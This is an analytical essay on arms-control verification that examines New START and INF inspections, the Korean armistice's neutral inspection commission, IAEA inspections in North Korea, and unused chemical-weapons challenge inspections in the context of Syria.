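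Inspections under New START went well for nine years. By the time the Federation of American Scientists published *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications. Each country was allowed 18 inspections a year, or 324 between them over nine years, so they must have used almost all of them. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters in 2012 that when Russia declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one soon afterwards, and the two sides often inspected each other within days (*Air & Space Forces Magazine*).

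### The only penalty was to do the same

Gottemoeller was describing reciprocity when it was going well, but it was also the treaty's only real sanction. If one side refused inspectors, the other could do the same or leave the treaty. The loss from being caught, L in the earlier algebra, was therefore whatever the cheating government would lose if the other side stopped cooperating. L could be large for a government that wanted to see its rival's missiles and keep them limited, but it was close to zero for one that had lost interest in doing so.

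Russia showed how small L could get. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, and the commission held its last meeting in October 2021. In August 2022 Russia stopped cooperating with inspections. PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* describes this as a protest against American support for Ukraine, while Russia cited obstacles to its own inspections in the United States. The commission was going to discuss the problem in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*.

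In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, although it promised to stay within the treaty's limits on weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but this had no practical effect.

On 1 June 2023 the Biden administration responded by barring Russian inspectors and withholding data from American missile tests. It called these countermeasures reversible, hoping Russia would return to compliance. But Russia had not asked to send an inspection team since 25 February 2020, according to a State Department fact sheet (2023), so withdrawing its right to inspect was unlikely to change its mind. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) found Russia still refusing inspections, commission meetings, data and notifications.

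Leaving the treaty would have been a heavier response, but it would also have freed Russia from the treaty's limits. The weakness of reciprocity as a punishment is that the harshest response gives up the agreement the injured side is trying to save.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The United States eventually used that response against Russia's breach of the INF Treaty. Inspections had ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. When Russia later developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, the United States could no longer send inspectors and had to detect the breach by national technical means. It accused Russia of violating the treaty in successive compliance reports from 2014 to 2018.

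Continuing the inspections for longer might not have made much difference. The inspectors' rights covered sites that had held the old missiles, and the resident team in Russia monitored one plant for ballistic missiles, so a new cruise missile could have come from somewhere else. In 2018 some analysts suggested a swap, in which Americans would examine the 9M729 and Russians would examine American launchers in Romania that Moscow had complained about. The swap never happened. It would have shown the Americans what the missile looked like, but the dispute was about how far it could fly, which is easier to learn from a flight test than from a parked missile.

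Detection did not lead to compliance. The Special Verification Commission met about the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) records no progress at the first meeting. The United States also announced diplomatic, military and economic measures. In February 2019 it gave formal notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its participation the same day. The treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to a later edition from the Congressional Research Service.

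The result fits Iklé's argument. Withdrawal freed America to build the same kind of missile, but Russia kept its own. America had at least persuaded its NATO allies, who supported its decision, but five years passed between the public accusation and the end of the treaty.

### What monitoring remains

New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those six months had passed by August. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026), Russia had offered to keep the main limits for the time being, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks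 Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

There has been little diplomacy since then. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reports that the Russian, Chinese and American presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. President Trump wants a three-way treaty. China has resisted, partly because its arsenal is much smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

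No treaty now gives the United States or Russia the right to inspect the other's nuclear forces or receive regular data about them, though both still have satellites and other intelligence. A 1988 agreement still requires them to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, because it does not depend on New START, which has expired. Both were still giving notice in November 2025. These notices help prevent a test from looking like an attack, but they do not include a count of the other side's warheads.

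### How much did the inspectors contribute?

A sceptic could argue that the inspectors had little to do with the INF Treaty's success. Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted the deal, and no inspector could have made the Soviet Union give up missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, against 856 for the United States. The two countries had also observed the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified, until 1986 without inspectors, relying mainly on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance.

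Satellites could also cover far more ground than an inspection team, which saw one site for one day. The INF Treaty used this by letting each side ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs at bases for certain legal mobile missiles and bring the missiles and launchers outside. The host had six hours to comply and then had to leave everything in view for up to six more hours, so a satellite could count the launchers at a whole base.

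Satellites could not see inside the canisters at Votkinsk. Without inspectors at the gate, the United States would have had to trust that each canister held an SS-25, or insist that the Soviets stop making a legal missile there. This was a narrow problem, but a treaty can fail over one like it. The inspectors made it possible to ban one missile while the same factory went on building its near-twin.

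The end of New START inspections also helps show what they contributed. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but it is much harder to check from above how many warheads a missile carries. After inspections stopped, the United States could no longer verify Russia's deployed warheads precisely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It still judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022, but data from past inspections would have become less useful for such estimates every year.

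On-site measurements could also clear a country of a false accusation. In 1987 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. American officials had estimated the size of the explosions from distant seismic readings. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, recalls that the agencies split three to three over whether the Soviets had probably cheated. The estimates had to be corrected for differences between the rock at the Soviet test site and the rock in Nevada, and the official correction was much too low. In 1988 Americans took measurements at the Soviet site, and in 1990 the US government dropped the charge. Some seismologists had already worked out the right correction, but Hafemeister thinks the on-site measurements were needed to change the politics.

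Politics may have been the main reason for having so many inspectors. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued that years of claims about Soviet cheating, many of them from Reagan, had persuaded the American public that only on-site inspection could prevent it. The INF Treaty needed many inspections to look better than its predecessors. This explains a lot about the treaty's design, but it does not mean the inspections achieved nothing. If the Senate would not have approved the treaty without them, they helped to destroy 2,692 missiles, whether or not they ever deterred cheating.

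Shared interest was probably the main reason the treaties held, since both broke down once Russia decided it no longer wanted to keep their terms. While that interest lasted, inspectors settled doubts that satellites could not. No one knows how much cheating the inspections deterred, because the thirteen quiet years at Votkinsk would look the same whether the Soviets and Russians were afraid of getting caught or had never planned to build another SS-20.

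### Inspection without inspectors

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed a way to keep New START's limits when on-site inspection was not possible. Morić and Korda noted that Russia opposed intrusive inspections, and they thought an equally strong successor treaty was unlikely in the near term. Their interim agreement would restore data exchanges and notifications, and each side would help the other monitor it by satellite, an approach they call "cooperative technical means".

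A government would open its silo doors as a satellite passed overhead so the other side could check for missiles inside. It would put markings or codes on mobile launchers and bombers to make them easier to count. Radar satellites, which can image through cloud, would monitor warhead stores for unusual traffic.

Counting warheads is the hardest part. Morić and Korda suggest either of two methods. The first is to assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, much as New START counted every bomber as carrying one. This is simple but can be badly wrong about any particular missile. The second is to uncover the top of a missile during a satellite pass so the other side can count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The other side could not tell a real warhead from a decoy by satellite, so the count would give only an upper limit, though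 that is often enough for a treaty that sets a maximum.

The proposal needs no visas or foreign officers at secret bases, and Morić and Korda hope that a non-binding version might attract China and other nuclear powers. They accept that it would leave more uncertainty than inspections do. It would also struggle with some of the problems that inspectors were there to solve. At Votkinsk, where the factory was allowed to ship sealed railcars, a satellite would have seen a railcar leave but not what was inside it.

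Verification without inspectors would still require cooperation, because each country would have to open its silos and uncover its missiles for the other's satellites to see. If Russia stopped doing so, the United States would see only closed silo doors, and its most obvious response would be to close its own.

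## What happened in Korea when inspectors could only report?

In 1956 the United Nations Command, the American-led force defending South Korea, expelled neutral inspectors from the South because North Korea had shown them almost nothing in nearly three years. North Korea also obstructed the IAEA in the 1990s. The agency's inspectors still showed within months that North Korea's account of its plutonium could not be right, but North Korea went on to build a bomb.

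### Neutral on paper

The Korean War ended with an armistice on 27 July 1953. Under *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953), neither the UN Command nor the North Korean and Chinese forces could bring additional aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons or ammunition into Korea. Paragraph 13(d) let them replace what they had lost or worn out, piece for piece, with equipment of the same type and effectiveness. Replacements had to come through ten named ports of entry, five on each side, and the importing side had to report every shipment.

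A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was responsible for watching the ports. The UN Command had wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023), an edition of Swiss diplomatic documents, describes how the northern negotiators refused and, in December 1951, proposed neutral inspectors who would stay at the ports. "Neutral" meant only that a country had sent no combat forces to the war. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland. The northern side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies, after the UN Command had rejected the Soviet Union.

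Each pair of countries supplied two of the commission's four members and half the officers on its twenty inspection teams. Ten teams were stationed at the ports, and ten mobile teams waited near Panmunjom, on the armistice line, to investigate reported violations elsewhere. A report had to come from the whole team, since anything an individual member submitted counted as "information only". The commission passed its findings to a Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman. That body was supposed to settle violations by negotiation, and only the opposing commanders could enforce anything.

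With the votes split evenly, no breach could become a finding unless the accused side's own nominees agreed to it.

### Apples and missing log books

The inspection teams in North Korea had little to inspect. In *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, Jonsson (2006) reports that they had to announce their checks two hours ahead and could not see original documents. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the cargo always matched the North Korean figures exactly. At Sinanju there was no traffic. Sven Grafström, head of the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju in November 1953 with a party of around thirty, including interpreters and liaison officers. They found boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap metal at the other.

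New weapons probably came in by other routes. TIME reported in 1957 that the northern side had built railway tracks around the ports. Grafström thought that effective control would need at least a hundred or so inspection sites instead of five.

The paperwork was no more convincing. In 1954 Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, gave Parliament a comparison of what each side had reported to the commission by the end of February. Hansard, the parliamentary record, has the figures:

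| Reported to the commission | UN Command | Northern side |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft brought in | 2,434 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft taken out | 2,838 | 0 |
| Armoured vehicles brought in | 62 | 0 |
| Weapons brought in | 8,189 | 1 |
| Weapons taken out | 57,548 | 9 |
| Military personnel arriving | 180,364 | 9,836 |

Lloyd said the Chinese forces in Korea were at least as large as the UN Command's. It is hard to believe that they and the North Koreans needed only one new weapon in seven months.

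The commission's best chance to prove a violation came in October 1953, when the UN Command asked for a mobile team to inspect Uiju airfield. The UN Command said the North had smuggled in crated fighter aircraft since the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit, asking how this could be possible. When the team got there, it found no crates, but according to Lloyd it saw many new combat aircraft.

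The aircraft were legal if they had arrived before 27 July. Log books might have shown when they arrived, but the North Koreans would not produce them. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war, but the Swedes and Swiss would not sign, and the commission sent no report.

American intelligence was not much clearer. A CIA document from the period mentions about 200 aircraft, 100 of them MiG-15 jets, that were apparently moved in crates before the armistice, and others that arrived after it, in August. If that is right, both sides of the argument about Uiju may have been partly correct. The document also records that the American air command in the region had reported no information to substantiate a violation. TIME later reported that the North had no jets when the war ended, which is probably wrong.

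Lloyd described three ways the Polish and Czechoslovak members and their hosts could defeat an inspection. A two-to-two vote stopped a team from setting out. If the team did set out, the host could refuse it proper facilities, and if it saw something anyway, half its members could refuse to agree on a report. Between November 1953 and January 1954, the UN Command asked four times for an investigation into claims that the North was keeping South Korean prisoners in its army, but no team went.

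Lloyd's government had fought on the southern side, so he was hardly an impartial witness. But *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, a Charles University history project's page on the Czechoslovak delegation, mentions internal reports that also describe North Korean obstruction, including false information.

The South was more open at first, but from April 1954 it also stopped showing inspectors original documents and required them to apply before checking troop rotations. Grafström had already found the UN Command careless in its reporting. South Korea's government never accepted the commission as neutral, and around New Year 1955 the country's chief of police told the Polish and Czechoslovak members that he could not guarantee their safety.

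### The inspectors leave and the weapons arrive

The commission was a greater burden on the UN Command, which reported more than the other side and got almost no information back. Jonsson quotes Iklé, who later wrote that the Americans came to see the commission as "worse than useless", because it could do nothing about the North's build-up but inhibited their response to it. The Americans also suspected the Polish and Czechoslovak officers of spying, the danger Coe and Vaynman describe.

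Sweden and Switzerland wanted to leave too, but only if both sides agreed, because leaving at American request would have damaged their neutrality. They negotiated a cut from five port teams to three on each side, which the UN Command accepted in August 1955. They then proposed moving the remaining teams to the demilitarised zone. The northern side rejected this and offered instead to keep one team on each side.

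*141. Memorandum of a Conversation* (Office of the Historian, 1956), an American diplomatic record, shows why Washington disliked the offer. In May 1956, Robert Murphy of the State Department told allied diplomats that the UN Command would have to either close all its ports but one, leaving its supplies vulnerable to air attack, or face constant demands to inspect the others. He expected the North to keep ignoring its ports anyway. Belgium opposed any unilateral action that appeared to depart from the armistice, and the Dutch representative thought some kind of control should continue.

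On 31 May the UN Command announced it was suspending the inspection provisions in its territory. The northern side offered to withdraw the teams temporarily if it could still send periodic inspections south, according to Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea*, a newspaper report from that June. The UN Command refused. By 12 June all the teams were back at Panmunjom. In its report to the United Nations, the Command called the suspension a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken (Office of the Historian's *164. Editorial Note*). But the armistice required both sides to agree to any amendment, so Jonsson counts the suspension as a violation too.

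The weapons clause lasted another year. By then the United States wanted to bring in modern arms, including some that could carry nuclear warheads. In the Office of the Historian's *216. Record of a Meeting* (1957), the British and Canadian representatives asked for detailed public evidence of northern violations. The Australian ambassador called the exercise essentially one of public relations and said it was extremely important to prove the breach. That should have been the commission's job, but the Americans had to rely on their own intelligence. They had no intention of asking the UN for permission, because that would let countries with no stake in Korea block the plan.

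On 21 June 1957 the UN Command declared itself free of paragraph 13(d) until the military balance was restored and the other side showed it would comply. TIME reported that the North had more than 500 jet fighters and 25 airfields by that spring. The North's air force had 625 planes, according to a State Department telegram in the National Security Archive (1957).

Iklé would have called this a restorative measure, since the UN Command took back the freedom it had given up. It came almost four years after the first complaint. The North kept its jets but now faced American aircraft that could drop nuclear bombs. It is unclear how far the breach caused the response. Northern cheating gave the Americans a good reason to cancel the limits, but they may have wanted to do so anyway. In January 1955, the Command's own leader had proposed abolishing the commission and cancelling the limits. The historian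 Kim Bo-Young, whom Jonsson cites, thinks the inspectors were removed to prepare for the new weapons.

The commission survived. With no inspections left to do, its officers analysed reports of troop movements and over time became a channel between the two sides. Zala and colleagues describe this channel as most useful during incidents. Northern officers told a Swedish delegate that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war. That was surely too generous, since two large armies also faced each other across the line, but neither side wanted the commission to go.

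### From inspector to Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board normally decides by simple majority, so no single government can block a finding. The Board can also cut off assistance and ask for equipment back, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights, but these measures don't hurt a state that doesn't want the assistance, equipment or membership.

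The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that the Statute uses "shall" at each step, which makes the process automatic in theory. But the 35 governments on the Board must first agree that there was a breach. There had been six cases of non-compliance by 2022, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Council (The Express Tribune, 2026).

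North Korea's safeguards agreement follows the standard text. Under Article 73, the agency can seek a special inspection, with access to places or information beyond the routine, if what the state has provided is inadequate. Article 77 requires the agency to consult the state first and obtain the extra access "in agreement with" it. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the inspection essential and urgent and call on the state to comply without delay, but inspectors still cannot enter by force.

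However, under Article 19 the Board can go to the Security Council without proving that a state diverted material, if the agency is unable to verify that no diversion took place. In the 1950s North Korea could avoid a finding by hiding the log books, but under the IAEA's rules hiding the evidence could itself lead to one.

### What the samples showed

In December 1985, North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose non-nuclear members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It should have brought a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months, but it did so in April 1992, nearly five years late, according to a history on a United Nations website. By then its small reactor at Yongbyon had been running for about six years.

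In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. It said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in only one campaign, in 1990, at a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste. Plutonium's make-up depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so the plutonium and waste from a single campaign should match each other and the reactor's history. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that the plutonium matched neither the waste nor the declared history of the fuel.

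The inspectors knew that North Korea's account was wrong, but not by how much. They could not rule out additional plutonium in "grams or kilograms", which could mean enough for a laboratory experiment or enough for a bomb. Examining the waste could help narrow that range, because separating larger quantities of plutonium could leave many thousands of cubic metres of waste, the Director General explained in a statement published by the IAEA. The agency had identified two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores.

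Officials had briefly visited one of the two sites in September 1992. The army controlled it, and it looked like a single-storey building, but the agency later learned that it had another level underground. The other site was covered and landscaped that autumn.

North Korea refused to let inspectors examine either site. It said both were military and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that it could not then ignore what it knew about the sites. The Director General offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, a form of managed access, as long as his inspectors could still take samples.

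On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General requested a special inspection, using a provision that the International Peace Institute (2010) describes as unused until then. On 25 February the agency's Board declared access essential and urgent. North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi war", and on 12 March it announced it was leaving the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council.

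The referral came 51 days after the request, and the procedure had worked as written. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

### The fuel comes out

In June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty. It let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but not carry out full inspections. By December the Director General was telling the Board that these checks no longer gave any meaningful assurance, even about the declared facilities.

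The fuel still inside the reactor was important evidence. North Korea said that the core was the original one, in which case the fuel should have shown the effects of years of irradiation. If it was a replacement, North Korea must have removed an earlier core, which could have supplied undeclared plutonium. To find out, inspectors needed to measure selected fuel rods and know where in the core each had been.

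In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel while inspectors were present. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), it did so hastily and in a way that prevented the agency from establishing the core's history. On 30 May the President of the Security Council called for immediate consultations, and on 10 June the IAEA Board suspended all technical assistance except medical aid. North Korea gave up its membership of the agency three days later, leaving the Board with few other benefits to withdraw.

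The episode was worse than the railcar dispute at Votkinsk because nobody could put the fuel back into the reactor and start the measurement again.

### What the freeze covered

A visit by former president Jimmy Carter in June 1994 defused the crisis, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its existing reactor programme. In return, the United States would arrange for light-water power reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, and North Korea would receive fuel oil.

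The freeze covered the small reactor, the Radiochemical Laboratory, the fuel fabrication plant and two larger, unfinished reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously to verify the freeze, and in its account the agency mentions no breach at those facilities before December 2002.

The inspectors made no such progress in checking North Korea's past nuclear activities. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until key components for the new reactors were due. By 2002, that date was expected to be mid-2005. The agency had said that it would need three to four years to check the original declaration, so even on its faster estimate it had to start by mid-2002 to finish in time. After 17 rounds of technical talks, North Korea still would not discuss the work.

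The freeze also did not cover any uranium enrichment plant. In October 2002 the United States said North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium, which is another way to make material for a bomb. The international consortium building the new reactors suspended the oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced it was ending the freeze. It began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and five days later it ordered the inspectors to leave.

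North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT again on 10 January 2003. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

### Did the inspectors buy time?

The inspectors' defenders can point out that a few samples turned a suspicion into an impartial finding, and that the crisis that followed ended in a deal. For eight years afterwards, inspectors could confirm that the plutonium plants at Yongbyon were idle. North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until more than thirteen years after the Board's referral.

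Critics can answer that the inspectors documented a failure. They never learned how much plutonium North Korea had separated before inspections began. The IAEA itself concluded in early 2003 that it had never had a complete picture of the country's nuclear activities or been able to give assurances that they were peaceful.

The bargain probably did more than inspection to delay North Korea's bomb. North Korea stopped its reactor in exchange for oil and the promise of power stations, and it ended the freeze soon after the oil stopped. Inspectors made the bargain easier to keep, because Washington did not have to take North Korea's word for what was happening inside the buildings. They could also show when the bargain had ended. But the freeze left the fuel from 1994 in the country, so North Korea gave up time more than the means to make a bomb.

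Better access could have helped, especially if it had come earlier. If North Korea had brought its safeguards agreement into force on time, inspectors could have been at Yongbyon by mid-1987, about a year after the reactor started and well before the declared plutonium campaign. They could have watched the first core instead of trying to reconstruct its history. Samples from beneath the military building might have helped show how much plutonium was missing. With a right to search beyond the frozen facilities, inspectors might have uncovered enrichment work, if anyone had known where to look.

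In the 1950s, log books could have shown when the aircraft at Uiju arrived. A fifth, truly neutral member would have let the commission reach a finding, if both sides could have agreed on one.

Some of these rights already existed on paper, though. North Korea refused a visit that the Board had called essential and urgent, and it could have refused a more clearly worded demand just as easily. Even an inspector with the power to halt work could only have ordered the operators to stop unloading the fuel in May 1994, and someone else would have had to enforce the order.

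More warning time would not have solved this either. Any undeclared plutonium probably dated from before the first inspection, so the IAEA was late in detecting the diversion. But it referred the case to the Security Council more than thirteen years before the nuclear test, whereas its timeliness goals run from one month to a year.

Only a stronger response could have made refusal worse for North Korea than compliance, and that would have been dangerous. In January 2003, RFE/RL (2003) reported that North Korea had responded to the prospect of Security Council sanctions by threatening war. Governments had reason to prefer another round of talks, even if North Korea could use the time. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme on 14 October 2006, five days after the test.

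## Why have challenge inspections for chemical weapons gone unused?

North Korea could keep inspectors away from its suspected waste stores partly because the IAEA needed its agreement for any extra access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and took effect in 1997, any member can have international inspectors sent to any place in another member's territory at about twelve hours' notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No other standing multilateral treaty gives inspectors a stronger right of access, but no government has ever requested such an inspection.

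The most likely reason is that a challenge inspection starts with a formal accusation, and governments have found easier ways to get inspectors into a country. They also had little reason to expect a damning report would lead to punishment. Syria, the treaty's worst known case of cheating, supports both explanations.

### From request to report

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Under the treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a government that doubts another's compliance should first try to settle the matter by talking, if possible. It can also ask the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, to get an explanation from the other government. The Council passes the question on within 24 hours, and the other government has ten days to answer. But a government can skip these steps and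 demand an inspection straight away.

A state that wants a challenge inspection sends its request simultaneously to the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), naming the site and giving the evidence behind its suspicion. The Council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection, which requires three quarters of all its members to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision.

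Blocking an inspection takes three quarters of the 41 members, or 31 votes, so it goes ahead if eleven members do nothing. If the same majority were needed to approve an inspection, those eleven could stop it by doing nothing. The neutral commission in Korea did require approval, and two of its four members could keep a team from setting out. The deadline also favours the inspectors, because 31 governments would have to agree to block the inspection within half a day.

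Federation of American Scientists' *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a copy of the treaty's detailed rules, gives the timetable for an undeclared site:

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 hours after landing | The host brings the team to the perimeter |
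| 108 hours after landing | The host gives the team access inside |
| 84 hours | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report |

The long wait between reaching the perimeter and entering the buildings gives the two sides time to dispute where the perimeter should be. The host may propose a different line as long as it encloses the whole area in the request, and if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours, the host's line is used. Including the twelve hours' notice, a host can have five days between learning which site is under suspicion and letting inspectors inside.

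In the meantime, inspectors can film the exits, check departing lorries, and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. However, they have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site, so someone could carry out a bag of documents.

Inside, the team works under managed access. The host may take the usual steps of shrouding items and switching off computers, and may also remove papers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present. It may ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is not part of the suspected violation, for example by lifting a corner of the shroud. A cheating host can haggle over each of these measures while the 84 hours run down.

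The final report covers the facts and how well the host cooperated, so it records obstruction even if the inspectors find nothing. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. It can take measures itself or recommend them to the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote.

### A right nobody has used

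The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Nor had any member requested an investigation of alleged use, a related procedure for suspected attacks. The OPCW's 2026 inspections in Syria took place under other mandates.

The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, and in May 2025 it sent 13 inspectors to Slovakia to practise with live chemical agents. Many of its members are less prepared. By the end of that month, 107 of the 193 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use, and 51 had not designated a point of entry, which could make it hard for inspectors to arrive on twelve hours' notice.

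One common explanation for the lack of requests is fear of retaliation. A government that demands an inspection may soon have inspectors at its own chemical plants or military bases. This is plausible but untested, because no government has made a request. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites more than a thousand times under the INF Treaty, so governments can accept reciprocal inspection. But those visits were routine and did not begin with an accusation of cheating.

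There is a better case that governments fear an inspection would find nothing. An accuser has to share the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source, and the accused country then has up to five days to remove evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused looks innocent, much like the host that moves its missile in Lippitz and Strait's analysis. The Council may also consider making the accuser pay some of the costs if it abused its right to request an inspection. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection, which might have settled the matter.

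Andersson Sundén and colleagues write instead that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron, which is why they want automatic triggers for inspecting AI. But nobody has used the right against countries without patrons either, so the record cannot show that patrons make the difference. A patron would also need thirty other votes on the Executive Council to stop an inspection. It can do more to protect the violator after the inspectors report, especially if it has a Security Council veto. This lowers r, the chance of a response in the earlier algebra, without changing p, the chance of detection. A government that expects no response has little reason to risk the diplomatic consequences of requesting an inspection.

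The OPCW describes alternatives to challenge inspections. Over the past decade, its members have asked it for improvised missions in countries including Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. It has offered technical help with Ukraine's efforts to identify who used chemical weapons. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* supports that work and accuses Russia of habitually using prohibited chemicals. Helping Ukraine is easier than forcing inspectors on Russia, but it cannot show what Russia has in its own stores.

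The right to request a challenge inspection might deter cheating even if it goes unused, because a government can never be sure that nobody will invoke it. But the chance of being caught this way is the chance that someone requests an inspection multiplied by the chance that inspectors then find something. If those are 2% and 80%, a government that cheats has only a 1.6% chance of being caught by a challenge inspection. After nearly three decades without a request, it would have little reason to assume that the chance of one is much higher than 2%.

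### What Syria left out

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013 under Western pressure over poison gas attacks on the opposition, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026). The month before, a sarin attack on Ghouta, in the Damascus suburbs, had killed more than 1,300 people. Syria declared a stockpile of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have been destroyed, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 facilities, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026).

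But inspectors soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. They have raised 26 issues since 2014, and only seven had been settled by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a decision by its Executive Council, refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" under Bashar al-Assad's government. As in North Korea, inspectors could tell the declaration was wrong, but not how much was missing or where it was.

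*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection instead of launching missiles at Syria. An inspection would have been much safer, and it would have set deadlines for the Syrian government. If Assad's officials had missed them, the inspectors would have reported it.

An accuser has to name a particular site, and in Syria the difficulty was knowing which one. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in its chemical weapons program. After Assad fell, inspectors visited more than 20 locations with the new government's help. By May 2026 they thought at least four of these might be places Syria should have declared. An accuser in 2018 would probably have had worse odds of finding such a site, because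 Assad's officials would have controlled the road to it.

OPCW teams were already working in Syria under other mandates, so permission to enter was not the main obstacle either. The teams needed honest records and officials willing to talk, and a challenge inspection could not have forced the government to provide either one.

### Naming the attacker

Inspectors eventually got further in investigating who had carried out the gas attacks. The OPCW's Director-General had created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemicals as weapons, but it had no mandate to assign responsibility (International Peace Institute, 2017). In 2015 the Security Council set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible.

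The Security Council had already threatened, in Resolution 2118 of September 2013, to impose measures under its enforcement powers if Syria did not comply or if anyone there used chemical weapons. Any measures needed another vote, so the resolution worked as a referral rather than an enforcement trigger. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria. That autumn Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which closed in November.

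The OPCW's members then bypassed the Security Council. In June 2018 the Conference of the States Parties, where nobody has a veto, created an Investigation and Identification Team to name those responsible. Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of the attacks and chlorine against a hospital in the third. OPCW officials had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

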